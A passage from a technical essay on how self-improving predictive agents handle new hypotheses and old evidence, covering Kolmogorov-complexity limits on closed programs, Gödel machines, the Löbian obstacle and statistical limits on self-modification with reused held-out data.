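So if the agent introduces the last-symbol model today with a weight of one in a thousand, conditioning on the 100 symbols it already knows does not change that weight. By the same reasoning, the known anomaly in Mercury's orbit could not have supported general relativity in 1915.

One reply is to drop the assumption of logical omniscience and treat Einstein's discovery that his theory entailed the anomaly as the new evidence. The agent with the alternating record likewise learns something when it calculates that the last-symbol model assigns the record a probability of 1/5,100. But suppose a programmer supplied the model along with that calculation. The agent would then never have the model without the result, yet the record would seem to support the model just as strongly.

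Another reply, which the philosopher Colin Howson defended, is to consider what the agent's probabilities would have been if it had not known the evidence. For a person this can be impossible to work out, since nobody knows what Einstein would have believed without the Mercury observations. A program can work it out if it has kept its original prior and its raw record. It can add the new hypothesis to that prior and process the old data again from the beginning. The last-symbol model gains its 90.7 bits this way.

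The program still has to choose a starting weight for a hypothesis that it may have thought of only because it saw the data. For any record of 100 binary symbols, it could write a hypothesis that makes that exact record certain. If it gave this hypothesis a starting weight of one in a thousand, the perfect fit would outweigh the support for any hypothesis not built from the data. But there are 2^100 of these made-to-fit hypotheses, one for each possible record, and before seeing the data the agent had no reason to single out this one. If they all get equal weight, together they give every record a probability of 2^−100, as a fair coin does, and the advantage disappears. An agent that tries many models and forgets how many it has tried can make the same mistake less visibly.

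The record can't settle some choices between hypotheses. "The symbols alternate forever" and "the symbols alternate until the 100th and are all 1s after that" fit it equally well but give different next symbols. The agent's prediction depends entirely on the weights it gives them, and reprocessing the data can't improve those weights.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New theory about old evidence*, try to make room for new hypotheses in advance. Their agent always reserves some probability for a catch-all, the possibility that none of its current hypotheses is true. It might give the coin model 90% and the catch-all 10%. When it thinks of the last-symbol model, it gives that model some of the catch-all's probability and leaves the ratios among the old hypotheses unchanged. Old evidence can then support the new model. The catch-all makes no definite predictions, so they represent it by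 a set of probability assignments instead of a single one.

*On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* shows that this scheme loses the classical guarantee that the agent's predictions will eventually agree with those of the true hypothesis once it has been proposed. Convergence can fail if false hypotheses, each made to fit the past, keep arriving forever. The paper offers a forward-looking version that restores a form of the guarantee. The agent treats a new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the agent did, so the hypothesis gains no advantage from fitting old data.

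For an agent that receives no new data, that safeguard removes almost all the benefit of inventing hypotheses. Suppose the agent invents the hypothesis that each symbol differs from the last with probability 98%, and gives it a weight of one in a thousand. If past data don't count, the agent's probability for a 0 rises only from 50% to 50.05%. The hypothesis would overtake the coin model after 11 more alternating symbols, but those would be new data. The safeguard would also have kept the anomaly in Mercury's orbit from counting as evidence for general relativity. By contrast, Deborah Mayo (2017) argues in *The Conversion of Subjective Bayesian, Colin Howson* that the anomaly was good evidence because people had known about it for so long and every earlier attempt to explain it had been ad hoc.

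### Is the change still Bayesian?

An agent that adds the last-symbol model and replays its record ends up with the same posterior it would have had if its original prior had included that model. But adding the model isn't a Bayesian update, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero. In Benthall's scheme, it is a change to the prior, the one factor he says an agent can't improve intelligently.

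Benthall is right by the coin model's probabilities. Switching to 98% would raise the expected loss on the next symbol from 1 bit to 2.85, so an agent that was certain of the coin model would refuse. But a prior of zero on the last-symbol model might only mean that the programmers never thought of it, or that considering it would have taken too much computation. An agent that allows for such omissions has a good reason to look for new models and test them on its old data, and Benthall's argument doesn't cover that case.

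Grünwald and van Ommen show that, for small enough η, weakened updating is equivalent to ordinary Bayesian updating on a different model that does contain the truth, although it looks like a more serious departure from Bayes. This explains why it works, but the agent could not write that model down, because the model's definition includes the true process. Widening the prior is a more direct way to restore ordinary Bayes. The 2014 version points out that the trouble with the biases 0.2 and 0.8 disappears if the agent adds every bias in between. In the regression problem, the agent would have to add every possible mixture of the existing hypotheses, which is far too many to compute with. The prior was too narrow in both cases, and an agent with limited computation may have to change its updating rule instead of widening its prior.

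## Can a closed program turn itself into a more general predictor?

An agent that adds the last-symbol model to its hypotheses can predict alternating sequences, which it could never do with the coin model alone. There is an argument that a closed program, meaning one that is deterministic and receives no input after it starts, can't keep extending its range like this until it can learn any pattern. The complexity of a closed program hardly grows, and a predictor that can learn every pattern up to a certain complexity must have about that much complexity itself. Both claims are theorems, but people dispute what they imply for a program that tries to improve itself.

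### The complexity of a closed program

Complexity here again means Kolmogorov complexity, K, the length of an object's shortest program. Let s₀ be everything in a closed program's memory at the start, including its code and any record of past observations, and let sₜ be the contents after t steps. One way to produce sₜ is to start from s₀ and simulate exactly t steps. The instructions for doing so need only s₀, the number t and a simulator of fixed length, so

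K(sₜ) ≤ K(s₀) + log₂ t + 2 log₂ log₂ t + constant

The first logarithm covers the binary digits of t, and the second covers a marker for where those digits end. The handbook chapter *Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (1990) gives a simple example of such slow growth. A program that amounts to "print n ones" needs only about log n bits, even though its output is n bits long.

A machine running at 10^18 steps per second since the beginning of the universe would have completed about 4 × 10^35 steps. The terms in t would then total about 133 bits, roughly the size of 17 characters of plain text.

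The growth isn't always zero, however. Peter de Blanc, whom McCabe (2008) quotes in *Is there a model for RSI?*, imagined a machine that builds a copy of itself with the model number raised by one. Its descendants are all different, and only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, so their complexity must eventually pass every limit. But it grows very slowly, since a model number of one trillion takes only 40 bits. If a program decides for itself when to stop and hand over to a finished successor, even the terms in t disappear, because "run s₀ until it stops" completely describes the successor.

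Levin's law limits how much information a program's state can contain about a particular thing outside the program, while the inequality above limits the state's total complexity, whatever the state is about.

### A sequence that defeats the predictor

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) connects complexity with the ability to predict. A predictor here is a program that reads the beginning of a binary sequence and predicts the next symbol. Some program must be able to generate the sequence, so it contains no true randomness. A predictor learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many errors on it, even if nobody can tell when the last error has occurred. Legg gives the predictor unlimited time, memory and data.

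Even so, every predictor has an infinite sequence on which it is always wrong. We can construct it one symbol at a time by running the predictor on the symbols so far and writing down the opposite of its prediction.

Consider a predictor that guesses whichever symbol has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie. Its first guess is 0, so its contrary sequence starts with 1. Its next guess is 1, so the next symbol is 0, which restores the tie. The contrary sequence is therefore 101010…, the alternating sequence that also defeated the coin model. Suppose this predictor is replaced with one that guesses whichever symbol has more often followed the latest symbol, or 0 if there is a tie. The new predictor learns the alternating sequence after two errors, but its own contrary sequence is almost as simple, consisting of 110 followed by 1100 repeated forever.

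A program that generates the contrary sequence needs only the predictor and a short routine that reverses each prediction. The contrary sequence is therefore at most a constant number of bits more complex than the predictor, so a simple predictor always fails on some simple sequence.

A predictor that gives probabilities fails too, because the generator can estimate those probabilities and always output the symbol to which the predictor gives the lower probability. The predictor then loses at least about one bit per symbol, so it does no better than assigning probability 1/2 to every symbol, even though the sequence is completely determined.

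### How complex must a general predictor be?

A simple predictor can learn some complex sequences. One that always predicts 0 learns every sequence that consists of 0s from some point on, including those that begin with a billion random symbols. Legg points out that slightly more sophisticated predictors can learn any repeating pattern, however complex the repeated block.

Generality is more demanding. Suppose a predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It doesn't learn its own contrary sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity above n. But the contrary sequence is at most a constant more complex than p. Therefore

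K(p) > n − constant

Predictors of this kind do exist, and they needn't be much more complex than the limit requires. There are 2^(n+1) − 1 possible programs of up to n bits. Some of them generate infinite sequences, while the rest stop or get stuck. Let h be the number that generate infinite sequences, and store h in the predictor. After k symbols, the predictor works as follows:

- It runs all the programs in parallel until h of them have each produced k + 1 symbols.
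- It discards those whose first k symbols differ from what it has observed.
- It takes the first remaining program in a fixed order and predicts that program's next symbol.

The programs that stop or get stuck have finite outputs, so after some point only the h endless ones can produce enough symbols. Any endless program that generates a different sequence eventually disagrees with the observations. Once they all have, the remaining programs agree and the predictor makes no more errors. Storing h takes at most n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits, or 1,021 bits for n = 1,000, and the rest of the code has a fixed length.

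The number h makes this predictor complex. Without h, the predictor couldn't determine whether a program that has stopped producing output is slow or permanently stuck. No single program could calculate h for every n, because a predictor containing such a program would need only about log n bits to specify n, which would make it simpler than Legg's limit allows.

### The limit on what a closed program can become

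Suppose a closed program turns itself into a predictor after t steps, and that predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. The predictor is part of the program's state, so the two inequalities combine to give

n < K(s₀) + log₂ t + 2 log₂ log₂ t + constant

Ignoring the constant, a program that starts with a complexity of one million bits (125 kilobytes) and runs for the age of the universe at 10^18 steps per second could therefore reach an n of at most about 1,000,133.

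A program may start far below this limit. For example, it might store the value of h for n = 1,000 but predict 0 every time. It then fails on a sequence of 1s, which has a complexity of only a few bits. If it rewrites itself to use h as described above, it will learn every sequence of complexity up to 1,000. The program becomes much more general without any input, but it contained the information that makes this possible from the start.

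If the program keeps rewriting itself while the sequence arrives, one can treat the entire process, including all the rewrites, as a single predictor that starts from the original code. That predictor has its own contrary sequence, so the limit is K(s₀) plus a constant, and the terms in t disappear. This version of the program is no longer closed, since it receives symbols, so Legg's limit does not require the program to be closed. Unlimited observations of the sequence don't raise the limit either, although information from another source, such as the value of h, could.

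### Why the power of a predictor can be unprovable

Before running a predictor, an engineer might want a proof that it learns every sequence of complexity up to n. A program might require the same kind of proof before rewriting itself. Legg shows that for any consistent formal system that can express such claims, there is a value of n above which the system can't prove any of them, even those that are true.

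A program could search through every possible proof in the formal system until it finds one showing that some predictor p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, and then print p. The program must contain n and a description of the formal system, which has a fixed length. For n = 1,000,000, specifying n takes about 30 bits. If the search succeeded, the program would be a description of p only about 30 bits longer than the fixed part needed for the formal system. But p must have a complexity of about a million bits. Unless the description of the formal system is about that long, the search can't succeed, so no such proof exists.

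Legg estimates that, for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language, the proofs stop being possible at an n on the order of 1,000. He concludes that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. The theorem applies only to claims of this form, so a program might still prove that a new version does the same calculations faster. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reversal to show that no test that always finishes can accept every genuine improvement and reject everything else.

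### Programs that write their successors

In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) asked a mailing list for a model of recursive self-improvement in which agents improve themselves without outside information. He excluded genetic algorithms, in which agents change at random and an external test selects among them. A few months later he offered his own model.

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) defines recursive self-improvement in terms of a goal, which is a function that scores every possible output. A program has that goal if its score never falls with more running time and keeps rising without reaching a maximum. Roughly, one program improves on another if it gets a higher score within the same time. A program P₁ is recursively self-improving if, on a special input, it prints a program P₂ that improves on it, P₂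 prints a P₃ that improves on P₂, and so on forever.

Mahoney proved that the complexity of the nth program grows no faster than log n, because P₁ and the number of times to repeat the printing step are enough to reproduce Pₙ. A million generations would add about 30 bits. Yampolskiy infers from this that a self-improving program could gain very little knowledge in practice.

The bound is correct, but the model also shows that improvement and complexity are different things. If the goal is to print as large a number as possible, and each program prints its running time plus its model number, then every program improves on the one before it. The improvement never ends, although the complexity grows only logarithmically. Nobody would regard such a series as becoming more intelligent, so the definition requires very little.

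Denis had argued that there is no real distinction between a program and its data. In a reply quoted in *A model of RSI* (Denis, 2008), Mahoney agreed that, by his own definitions, a program that rewrites itself is then no different from an ordinary program whose output would improve with more running time. He still wanted to reserve the term RSI for improvement that uses no external information beyond what was available at the start.

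*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) proves a more general theorem of this kind. It concerns yes-or-no questions that a program could answer correctly on every input, given unlimited time and access to some fixed source of answers, such as a database. An agent may revise its solver, its tests and the procedure that makes the revisions. If this process always finishes with the right answer, then some ordinary program with the same source could already do the task. The proof treats all the agent's parts as data and uses a universal machine to carry out the revisions one by one. The number of revisions can vary from input to input and needs no fixed limit.

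Self-modification can't produce an agent that solves the halting problem, which is to decide for every program whether it will ever stop. A fixed set of training data doesn't help, because an ordinary program could contain the same data. An agent can go further only if it can revise its answers. It can say that a program never stops, then correct itself if the program does stop. Each answer changes at most once and is eventually right, but an answer of "never stops" could still be wrong, however long it has stood.

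Lu's theorem limits practical improvement even less than Legg's. If the source of answers is computable, the class of tasks an agent can't leave includes everything any computer could ever do. Lu gives the example of an agent that keeps adding answers to a table, so it can quickly answer an ever-growing range of questions without leaving the class. Lu explicitly denies that the theorem puts a ceiling on practical improvement.

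### Does better prediction require more complexity?

Anton, a Twitter user, used the complexity argument in a supposed proof that recursive self-improvement is impossible. Anton defined intelligence as the ability to predict correctly and claimed that a more intelligent program must be more complex. Anton concluded that a program can't produce a more intelligent program because it can't produce a more complex one.

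The LessWrong post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* rejects the claim that better predictors must be more complex. An ideal Bayesian agent is fully specified by its prior, and a short program can describe a very broad prior. A worse predictor can be far more complex, because its description must include its particular mistakes. A commenter compares two programs that predict the height of a ball thrown on the Moon. One stores a hundred heights and interpolates between them, while the other calculates the ball's path as a parabola. If every number takes 20 bits, the stored heights take 2,000 bits. The parabola needs only the starting height, the starting speed and the strength of gravity, which take 60 bits. The simpler program also works for times outside the range of the stored data.

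Another commenter defends Anton by supposing that the first program is already the simplest possible at its level of accuracy. A more accurate successor would then have to be at least as complex, which would give the argument some force. But a program written by people is unlikely to start out that simple.

According to the comments, a universal interpreter, which can run any program given to it as data, also has a fixed complexity, but it can behave like a program of any complexity if someone supplies that program. A closed program can't get past the limit this way, because it receives nothing from outside. But the example shows that the complexity of a learner's code doesn't limit the complexity of what it can take in from outside.

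Legg's paper describes a simple but powerful predictor. After n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps. It keeps those that output the observed symbols followed by at least one more, and predicts the next symbol from the first of them in a fixed order. It learns every sequence that some program can generate fast enough to reach the nth symbol in fewer than 2^n steps for all sufficiently large n.

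| Predictor | Complexity | Sequences it is certain to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Always says 0 | Very low | All that end in 0s forever |
| Gives a million stored random answers, then always says 0 | About a million bits | All that end in 0s forever |
| Runs every short program for a limited time | Low | All that some program can generate fast enough |
| Stores h for n = 1,000 | About 1,000 bits | All of complexity up to 1,000 |

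A program that changed from the second predictor to the third would become nearly a million bits less complex and be able to predict far more sequences.

Anton's argument also leaves out speed. Suppose a Go program learns by playing against itself. Its code before the first game and its code with an instruction to play 10^20 games differ by only a few characters, so the trained player is at most about 80 bits more complex than the untrained one, if the program uses no outside randomness. Yet the trained player can make a good move now, while the untrained one would first have to play all those games. Yampolskiy presents an argument that a program improves nothing by producing a successor that solves a certain problem, because the original could already solve it. That is true only if one ignores how long the original takes.

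### Yudkowsky's non sequitur

In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) considered the general form of the argument years before Anton. He accepts that a closed system without a source of randomness can't increase its Kolmogorov complexity, and that a program that solves every problem of a certain kind up to complexity N must have a complexity of about N. His example is the halting problem for machines up to a given size. But he says it doesn't follow that a program becomes more able by becoming more complex.

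A program could increase its complexity by copying down random bits without learning anything. High complexity also doesn't guarantee the ability that the limit allows, and most programs are far below that limit. Yudkowsky says he would be astonished if any machine with 500 states solved the halting problem for all machines with up to 50 states.

He also imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which life evolves and builds a civilisation spanning galaxies. By the mathematical definition, the civilisation and everything it has ever learned contain about 400 bits of complexity. Yet the civilisation could be far better at mathematics than the person who wrote the program. The example shows that low complexity alone can't rule out great ability, but it doesn't show that any real program could improve this way, because no computer could run such a simulation.

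Yudkowsky doubts that opening the system would help much with mathematics. If a light in the sky flashed the correct answers to the halting problem, an agent couldn't recognise them as correct unless its designers had happened to build it to trust the light. If the sky displayed a proof instead, a closed program with enough memory could have found that proof by itself. This agrees with Legg's result that unlimited observations don't raise the limit on generality.

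Unlike mathematics, prediction can require information that computation can't supply, such as the result of an unseen coin toss. A closed program might simulate every possible universe and still be unable to determine which one contains it. Yudkowsky remarks that looking at the actual stars is useful for finding out where in the universe one is. Copying down a million random bits wouldn't help the program, but one relevant observation might be enough.

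### All sequences or one environment?

Legg's limit rules out a guarantee that covers every sequence of complexity up to n, but an agent with a fixed record needs to predict only the environment that produced that record. If that environment follows a computable rule, Legg shows that some predictor at most a constant more complex than the rule gets every symbol right. A much simpler predictor may eventually do just as well.

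Some individual sequences do require a complex predictor. For every n, Legg proves that there is a sequence of complexity about n that no predictor much simpler than n can learn. But the simple predictor that runs every short program learns all the sequences that some program can generate fast enough. Any program that generates a hard sequence must therefore, for infinitely many k, take at least 2^k steps to reach the kth symbol. At 10^18 steps per second, 2^200 steps would take about 5 × 10^34 years. Legg adds that the same holds for functions that grow even faster than 2^k. So an environment that a computer can simulate at any reasonable speed is not one of the hard cases.

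A closed program can't become a universal predictor, or even one that covers all sequences much more complex than itself. But it may still be far from its best performance in its own environment. For a program of a few megabytes, the limit is tens of millions of bits of complexity, and the rules that matter for its task may be far simpler.

A high limit also doesn't guarantee good predictions. Legg's definition of learning allows any finite number of errors, so a predictor might make a trillion mistakes before it learns a sequence. An agent that has 100 symbols and will receive no more can't wait for its errors to stop. The simple predictor is also too slow to use. After 100 symbols, it would have to run about 2^101 programs for 2^101 steps each to make its next prediction, which would take around 2 × 10^35 years at 10^18 steps per second.

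## How can an agent tell which changes are improvements from old data alone?

The program that stored h for n = 1,000 but always predicted 0 could become far more general by changing a few lines of its code. It would have to pick out that change from many others that do nothing or make it worse, without first trying them on its environment. Such an agent can look for a proof that a change helps, or test the change on observations it has set aside. Both take computation, so it also has to decide which changes are worth checking.

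### Proving that a rewrite pays

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite pays. The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher, a list of axioms and a utility function, such as the expected total reward over the rest of its life. For a predictor, the reward could be minus its log loss. The machine then works as follows:

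1. The searcher runs many short programs that write proofs. It gives each one running time in proportion to a probability fixed at the start, and keeps increasing the total.
2. Each of these programs proposes some replacement code and builds a proof line by line. It can add only axioms and valid inferences, so no proof contains an invalid step.
3. The searcher checks whether the last line is a "target theorem", which states that switching to the proposed code at a certain time gives higher utility than leaving the current code in place.
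4. If it is, and that time has not yet passed, the machine hands control to the new code. This code may overwrite all the software, including the searcher and the utility function.

If the machine leaves its current code in place, it keeps searching for something better. A target theorem therefore also implies that the machine wouldn't gain by waiting for another rewrite, and Schmidhuber calls the resulting changes globally optimal.

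The guarantee depends on the axioms, which Schmidhuber's theorem assumes are consistent but which can still be false. Axioms about the hardware and the starting code can be exact because engineers built both. But the axioms must also restrict how the environment produces the agent's inputs, since otherwise the agent could deduce nothing about future observations from past ones. Schmidhuber's examples range from the weak assumption that the environment follows some computable probability distribution to the strong assumption that it is completely predictable in a way known in advance.

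The machine can turn its stored observations into theorems, but the axioms determine what those observations imply about the future. If the axioms state that a sequence consists of independent coin flips, the machine will keep the coin model even after seeing 0101…01. Requiring a proof protects the machine against mistakes in reasoning but doesn't correct false assumptions.

An agent can justify some changes with hardly any assumptions about the environment. Schmidhuber's example is doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, which may be easy to justify without calculating exact utility. Other improvements have no proof, as in Legg's result on very general predictors, or have proofs too long for the machine to find in its lifetime. Schmidhuber isn't troubled by this, arguing that humans can't do much either when no proof exists. But people often adopt unproven methods because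 they worked in tests. His own earlier "success-story algorithm" does something similar, undoing self-modifications that were not followed by faster reward. Those rewards are new data, however, so an agent with a fixed record couldn't use the algorithm in that form.

### Trusting a successor

A proof is harder to find when the new code will also make decisions by proof. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem about formal systems that can express ordinary arithmetic. If such a system proves that a statement is true whenever the system can prove it, then the system also proves the statement.

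Suppose an agent acts only on proofs and wants to hand control to a faster version that reasons from the same axioms. The new version will take any action it can prove safe. To approve it in general terms, the agent has to prove, for every possible action, that if the axioms prove the action safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, the axioms would then prove every action safe, including ruinous ones. True axioms can't prove a ruinous action safe, so the agent can't approve its successor this way.

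Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this "Löbian obstacle" in 2013. One way around it is for the agent to hand control to a successor with weaker axioms, which the agent can prove trustworthy using its own. But if the agent starts with 100 layers of trust and each rewrite removes one, it can't justify the 101st rewrite.

Schmidhuber notes that a proof of a target theorem covers all later self-modifications that the present one affects. This holds for any proof the machine finds, but Löb's theorem blocks the most natural way to find one. Many useful changes to a predictor avoid the problem. For example, an agent can approve a new inference algorithm by proving that it computes the same posterior in less time, without relying on anything the new version may prove later. Logical inductors come to trust their own future probabilities, which suggests that probabilistic reasoning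 can go further, though this trust isn't guaranteed by any particular date.

An agent that accepts changes on approximate judgement risks making errors that grow. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) models agents whose actions can also change their future policy. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) uses a similar model, in which each action includes a choice of the next policy, to study agents that choose imperfectly. Suppose such an agent values reward 10% less for every step of delay and may make choices up to one unit worse than the best. A loss fifty steps away counts for only 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, of its full size, so the agent could adopt a policy that loses 194 units fifty steps later and still be within its margin of error today.

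### How repeated testing spoils a test

Most programs that edit their own code don't prove that their changes are improvements. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) observe in *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* that such systems repeatedly change their code and tools and report gains on benchmarks. An agent with a fixed record can test its changes in a similar way by fitting its models to one part of the record and scoring them on the rest.

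A single test of this kind is reliable. With 1,000 yes/no cases, a worthless candidate that is right half the time will usually score within about 3 percentage points of 50%. But if the agent tests 1,000 worthless candidates and keeps the best, the winner will typically score about 55% by chance. This is because the scores have a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and the highest of 1,000 independent scores is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. The winner will still be right only half the time on future cases.

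The agent can overestimate a candidate's accuracy much more if it uses the scores to build that candidate. Suppose it reverses the answers of every candidate that scored below 50%, then has all 1,000 vote on each case. The voters now average only 1.3 points better than chance on the held-out cases, but these small advantages add up. The vote scores about 79% on those cases and still 50% on new ones. The agent would have to test more than 10^70 independent, worthless candidates to find one that scored about 79% on the held-out cases by chance.

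The vote uses 1,000 scores, and each contains a little information about the held-out answers. A record of only the final candidate and its 79% score would hide this problem, because 79% would be overwhelming evidence of a real improvement if it came from the only test run.

### Reusing held-out data safely

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues (2015) developed Thresholdout, a procedure that lets an analyst consult the same held-out data many times without seeing it directly. For each candidate, it compares the score on the training data with the score on the held-out data. If the two differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training score, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out cases. If they differ by more, the candidate has probably overfitted, and the procedure returns the held-out score with random noise added. The procedure stops after a set number of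 these corrections.

The noise makes every answer nearly independent of any single held-out case, a property called differential privacy. An analyst who can barely detect individual cases can't tailor a candidate to them. The number of held-out cases needed grows only logarithmically with the total number of tests, and roughly with the square root of the number of corrections.

Dwork and colleagues demonstrated Thresholdout on artificial data with 10,000 attributes, none of them related to the labels. The training and held-out sets each had 10,000 cases. An analyst who picked attributes that seemed to predict the labels in both sets could build a classifier that scored about 63% on the held-out set, although its true accuracy was 50%. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%.

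In related work from the same year, the group also used a counting argument that needs no noise. Suppose the agent receives only "pass" or "fail" for each of up to 1,000 candidates, and stops testing once ten have passed. If it chooses each candidate by a fixed rule from the earlier results, the possible sequences of results could lead it to about 3 × 10^23 different candidates. With 1,000 held-out cases and a pass mark of 67%, the chance that any worthless candidate passes is below 5%. A pass mark of about 57% is enough for a list of 1,000 candidates chosen in advance, so letting earlier results guide the search raises the required mark by about ten points.

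The number of tests that n held-out cases can support therefore depends on how the agent chooses its candidates and what it learns from each test. The table shows how that number grows with n when the required accuracy is fixed.

| Choice of candidates | Answers returned | Number of reliable tests |
|---|---|---|
| All chosen in advance | Exact scores | Exponential in n |
| Each may depend on earlier scores | Exact scores | About n |
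| Each may depend on earlier scores | Noisy scores from a fast procedure | About n² |
| Each may depend on earlier scores | Scores from a procedure with unlimited computation | Exponential in n |

Doubling the held-out set doubles the number of adaptive tests it can support if the agent sees exact scores, and roughly quadruples that number if a fast procedure adds suitable noise to the scores. Thresholdout can support well over n² tests on a held-out set of size n, but only if few of them require a correction.

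Moritz Hardt, Thomas Steinke and Jonathan Ullman showed in two papers from 2014 and 2015 that, if one-way functions exist, no fast procedure can accurately answer many more than n² questions from n cases in the worst case. In the proof, an analyst who knows the true process encrypts the questions so that the procedure can evaluate them only on the cases it holds. The analyst gradually works out which cases those are, then asks a question on which they are unrepresentative. The proof applies only to fast procedures because one with unlimited computation could break the encryption.

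An agent that writes its own tests has no such opponent, and it doesn't know the true process either. It may therefore get more than n² useful tests out of its data, although the theorem rules out a fast procedure that guarantees this for every way of choosing tests. The agent also has to keep the program that proposes changes from reading the raw held-out cases directly, because otherwise no amount of noise in the reported scores will protect the test.

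### Keeping the reachable models bounded

Wang and colleagues consider how freely an agent can change its models without losing the guarantees of ordinary learning theory. Their agent uses the Gödel machine's rule, making a change only after proving that the change immediately increases its utility. But its utility need not measure its accuracy on future cases. If utility increases with a closer fit to the old data and, slightly, with a more flexible set of models, the agent can prove that it should adopt a set flexible enough to reproduce any labels. It will then fit the old data perfectly, but because it could have fit any labels equally well, that fit is no longer evidence that it can predict anything.

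The theorem uses three definitions:

- The VC dimension measures the capacity of a set of yes/no predictors. It is the largest number of inputs for which the set contains a predictor for every possible combination of answers. Rules of the form "yes if x is at least k" have a VC dimension of 1. They can give one input either answer, but they can't say yes to a smaller number and no to a larger one.
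- The reachable predictors are all those in any set of models that the agent could arrive at through changes its decision rule accepts.
- A set of predictors is learnable in the distribution-free sense if, for any desired accuracy and confidence, some fixed number of examples is enough whatever the true process is. With that many, the learner must come within the desired accuracy of the best predictor in the set.

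Wang and colleagues prove that self-modification preserves learnability if and only if the VC dimension of all the reachable predictors taken together is finite. An earlier version of the paper limited the VC dimension of each set of models separately, which is not enough. For example, if each version of the agent contains a single predictor that has memorised one list of answers, each version has a VC dimension of zero, but together they can match any list. Self-modification can then introduce the made-to-fit hypotheses one at a time.

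If the combined capacity is at most K, then with high probability every reachable predictor's error rate on m examples is close to its true error rate, within a margin proportional to

√( (K + log(1/δ)) / m )

where δ is the allowed chance of failure. The margin covers all the predictors at once, so it doesn't matter how many rewrites the agent makes or in what order. In whichever set of models it ends up, the predictor that fits the examples best is nearly the best one available.

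If the combined capacity is infinite, then for any m there are 2m inputs on which the reachable predictors can give every combination of answers. Suppose a fair coin decides the correct answer for each input, and the learner sees m examples drawn at random from these inputs. The examples cover at most half of the inputs, and any learner is wrong half the time on the rest. Its average error is therefore at least 1/4, although some reachable predictor makes no errors. Since this holds for every m, no fixed number of examples is enough.

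The paper turns the positive half of the theorem into a rule called Two-Gate. The agent accepts a change only if the new model stays within a family of capacity K and its held-out error is at least 2ε + τ lower than the old model's. Held-out error rates are reliable to within ε for the whole family, and τ is the improvement the agent requires. The old model's true error may be up to ε lower than its held-out error, and the new model's may be up to ε higher, so every accepted change lowers the true error by at least τ. If the true error starts at 50% and can't go below 10%, a τ of 2 percentage points allows at most 20 changes. The agent can reuse the same held-out data throughout, provided it fixed the family and the thresholds before seeing that data.

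This safety makes the rule very cautious. For a family of 1,000 predictors, 1,000 held-out cases and 95% confidence, a standard bound gives an ε of about 7.3 points. The agent would have to reject any change that improved its held-out score by less than 14.6 points, including most of the real improvements it is likely to find. With 100,000 cases, it could accept improvements as small as about 1.5 points. Any change the agent makes to the rule itself must also preserve the limit on capacity.

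An earlier version of the paper reports two small simulations. In one, an agent with 150 training examples and 60 held-out ones kept raising the degree of a polynomial classifier. A policy that accepted any increase in capacity unless it worsened the training loss ended with a test loss of 0.409, against 0.350 for Two-Gate. The simulation flipped 35% of the labels at random, so no predictor could expect a loss much below 0.35. But the capacity cap was 31 and the highest degree was 30. A polynomial of degree 30 in one variable has 31 coefficients, so if the classifier had a single input, the cap never rejected a change and every rejection came from the held-out test.

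The other simulation kept the set of models fixed and trained on 500 examples. The gap between training and test loss was smaller when training stopped after the combined size of its steps reached a preset budget than when it continued for 50,000 steps. Both results show that an agent can overfit by modifying itself, but they don't test whether finite capacity is the right boundary, since no simulation of this size can have infinite capacity.

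A "distribution-free" guarantee assumes nothing about which environments are more likely, so it must hold even in a world where a coin decides every answer. A learner that does badly there may do well in a world with regularities. An ideal Bayesian agent that gives positive weight to every computable hypothesis has infinite capacity, because for any finite list of answers, some program produces it. The agent therefore fails the criterion, yet its total excess log loss in any computable environment is at most log₂(1/w), where w is the environment's prior weight. The number of observations it needs depends on w, and no single number covers all environments.

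Wang and colleagues anticipate a similar objection from deep learning, where networks with enormous capacity often predict well. They reply that the risk accumulates over hundreds of changes, and that without capacity limits no learning guarantee is possible. The first point is plausible given the example of the vote, but the second is too strong because guarantees like the Bayesian one remain. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the theorem to safety training and warns that an agent whose capacity grows without limit may stop generalising from human corrections. The theorem shows that such an agent would lose a guarantee, but not that corrections would fail in any particular system.

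The theorem also assumes that examples are independent draws from one fixed process, so it doesn't apply to the alternating sequence, where each symbol depends on the last. Finite capacity isn't enough for an agent whose record will never grow. A family with K = 10,000 meets the theorem's condition, but with 100 examples the margin of error would be too wide to rule anything out.

### Deciding what to check

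Proofs and tests take time that the agent could spend on something else. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved that evidence that takes no time or effort to get never lowers the expected value of an agent's best decision, by the agent's own estimate. He later argued that a rational agent should also account for the time and effort it spends thinking. In *Do the Right Thing* (1991), Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea by treating a computation as an action. Its value is the expected improvement in the agent's later choice, minus the value lost by spending time on the computation.

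Suppose an agent's current program loses 10 bits per forecast. The agent has written three alternatives and expects each to lose 11 bits on average, so without further checks it would keep the current program. Each alternative's loss has two equally likely values, and a test on old data would reveal which is correct. The table treats each alternative separately.

| Possible losses of the alternative | Expected loss after the test | Value of the test |
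|---|---|---|
| 6 or 16 bits | 8 bits | 2 bits |
| 9 or 13 bits | 9.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| 10.5 or 11.5 bits | 10 bits | 0 |

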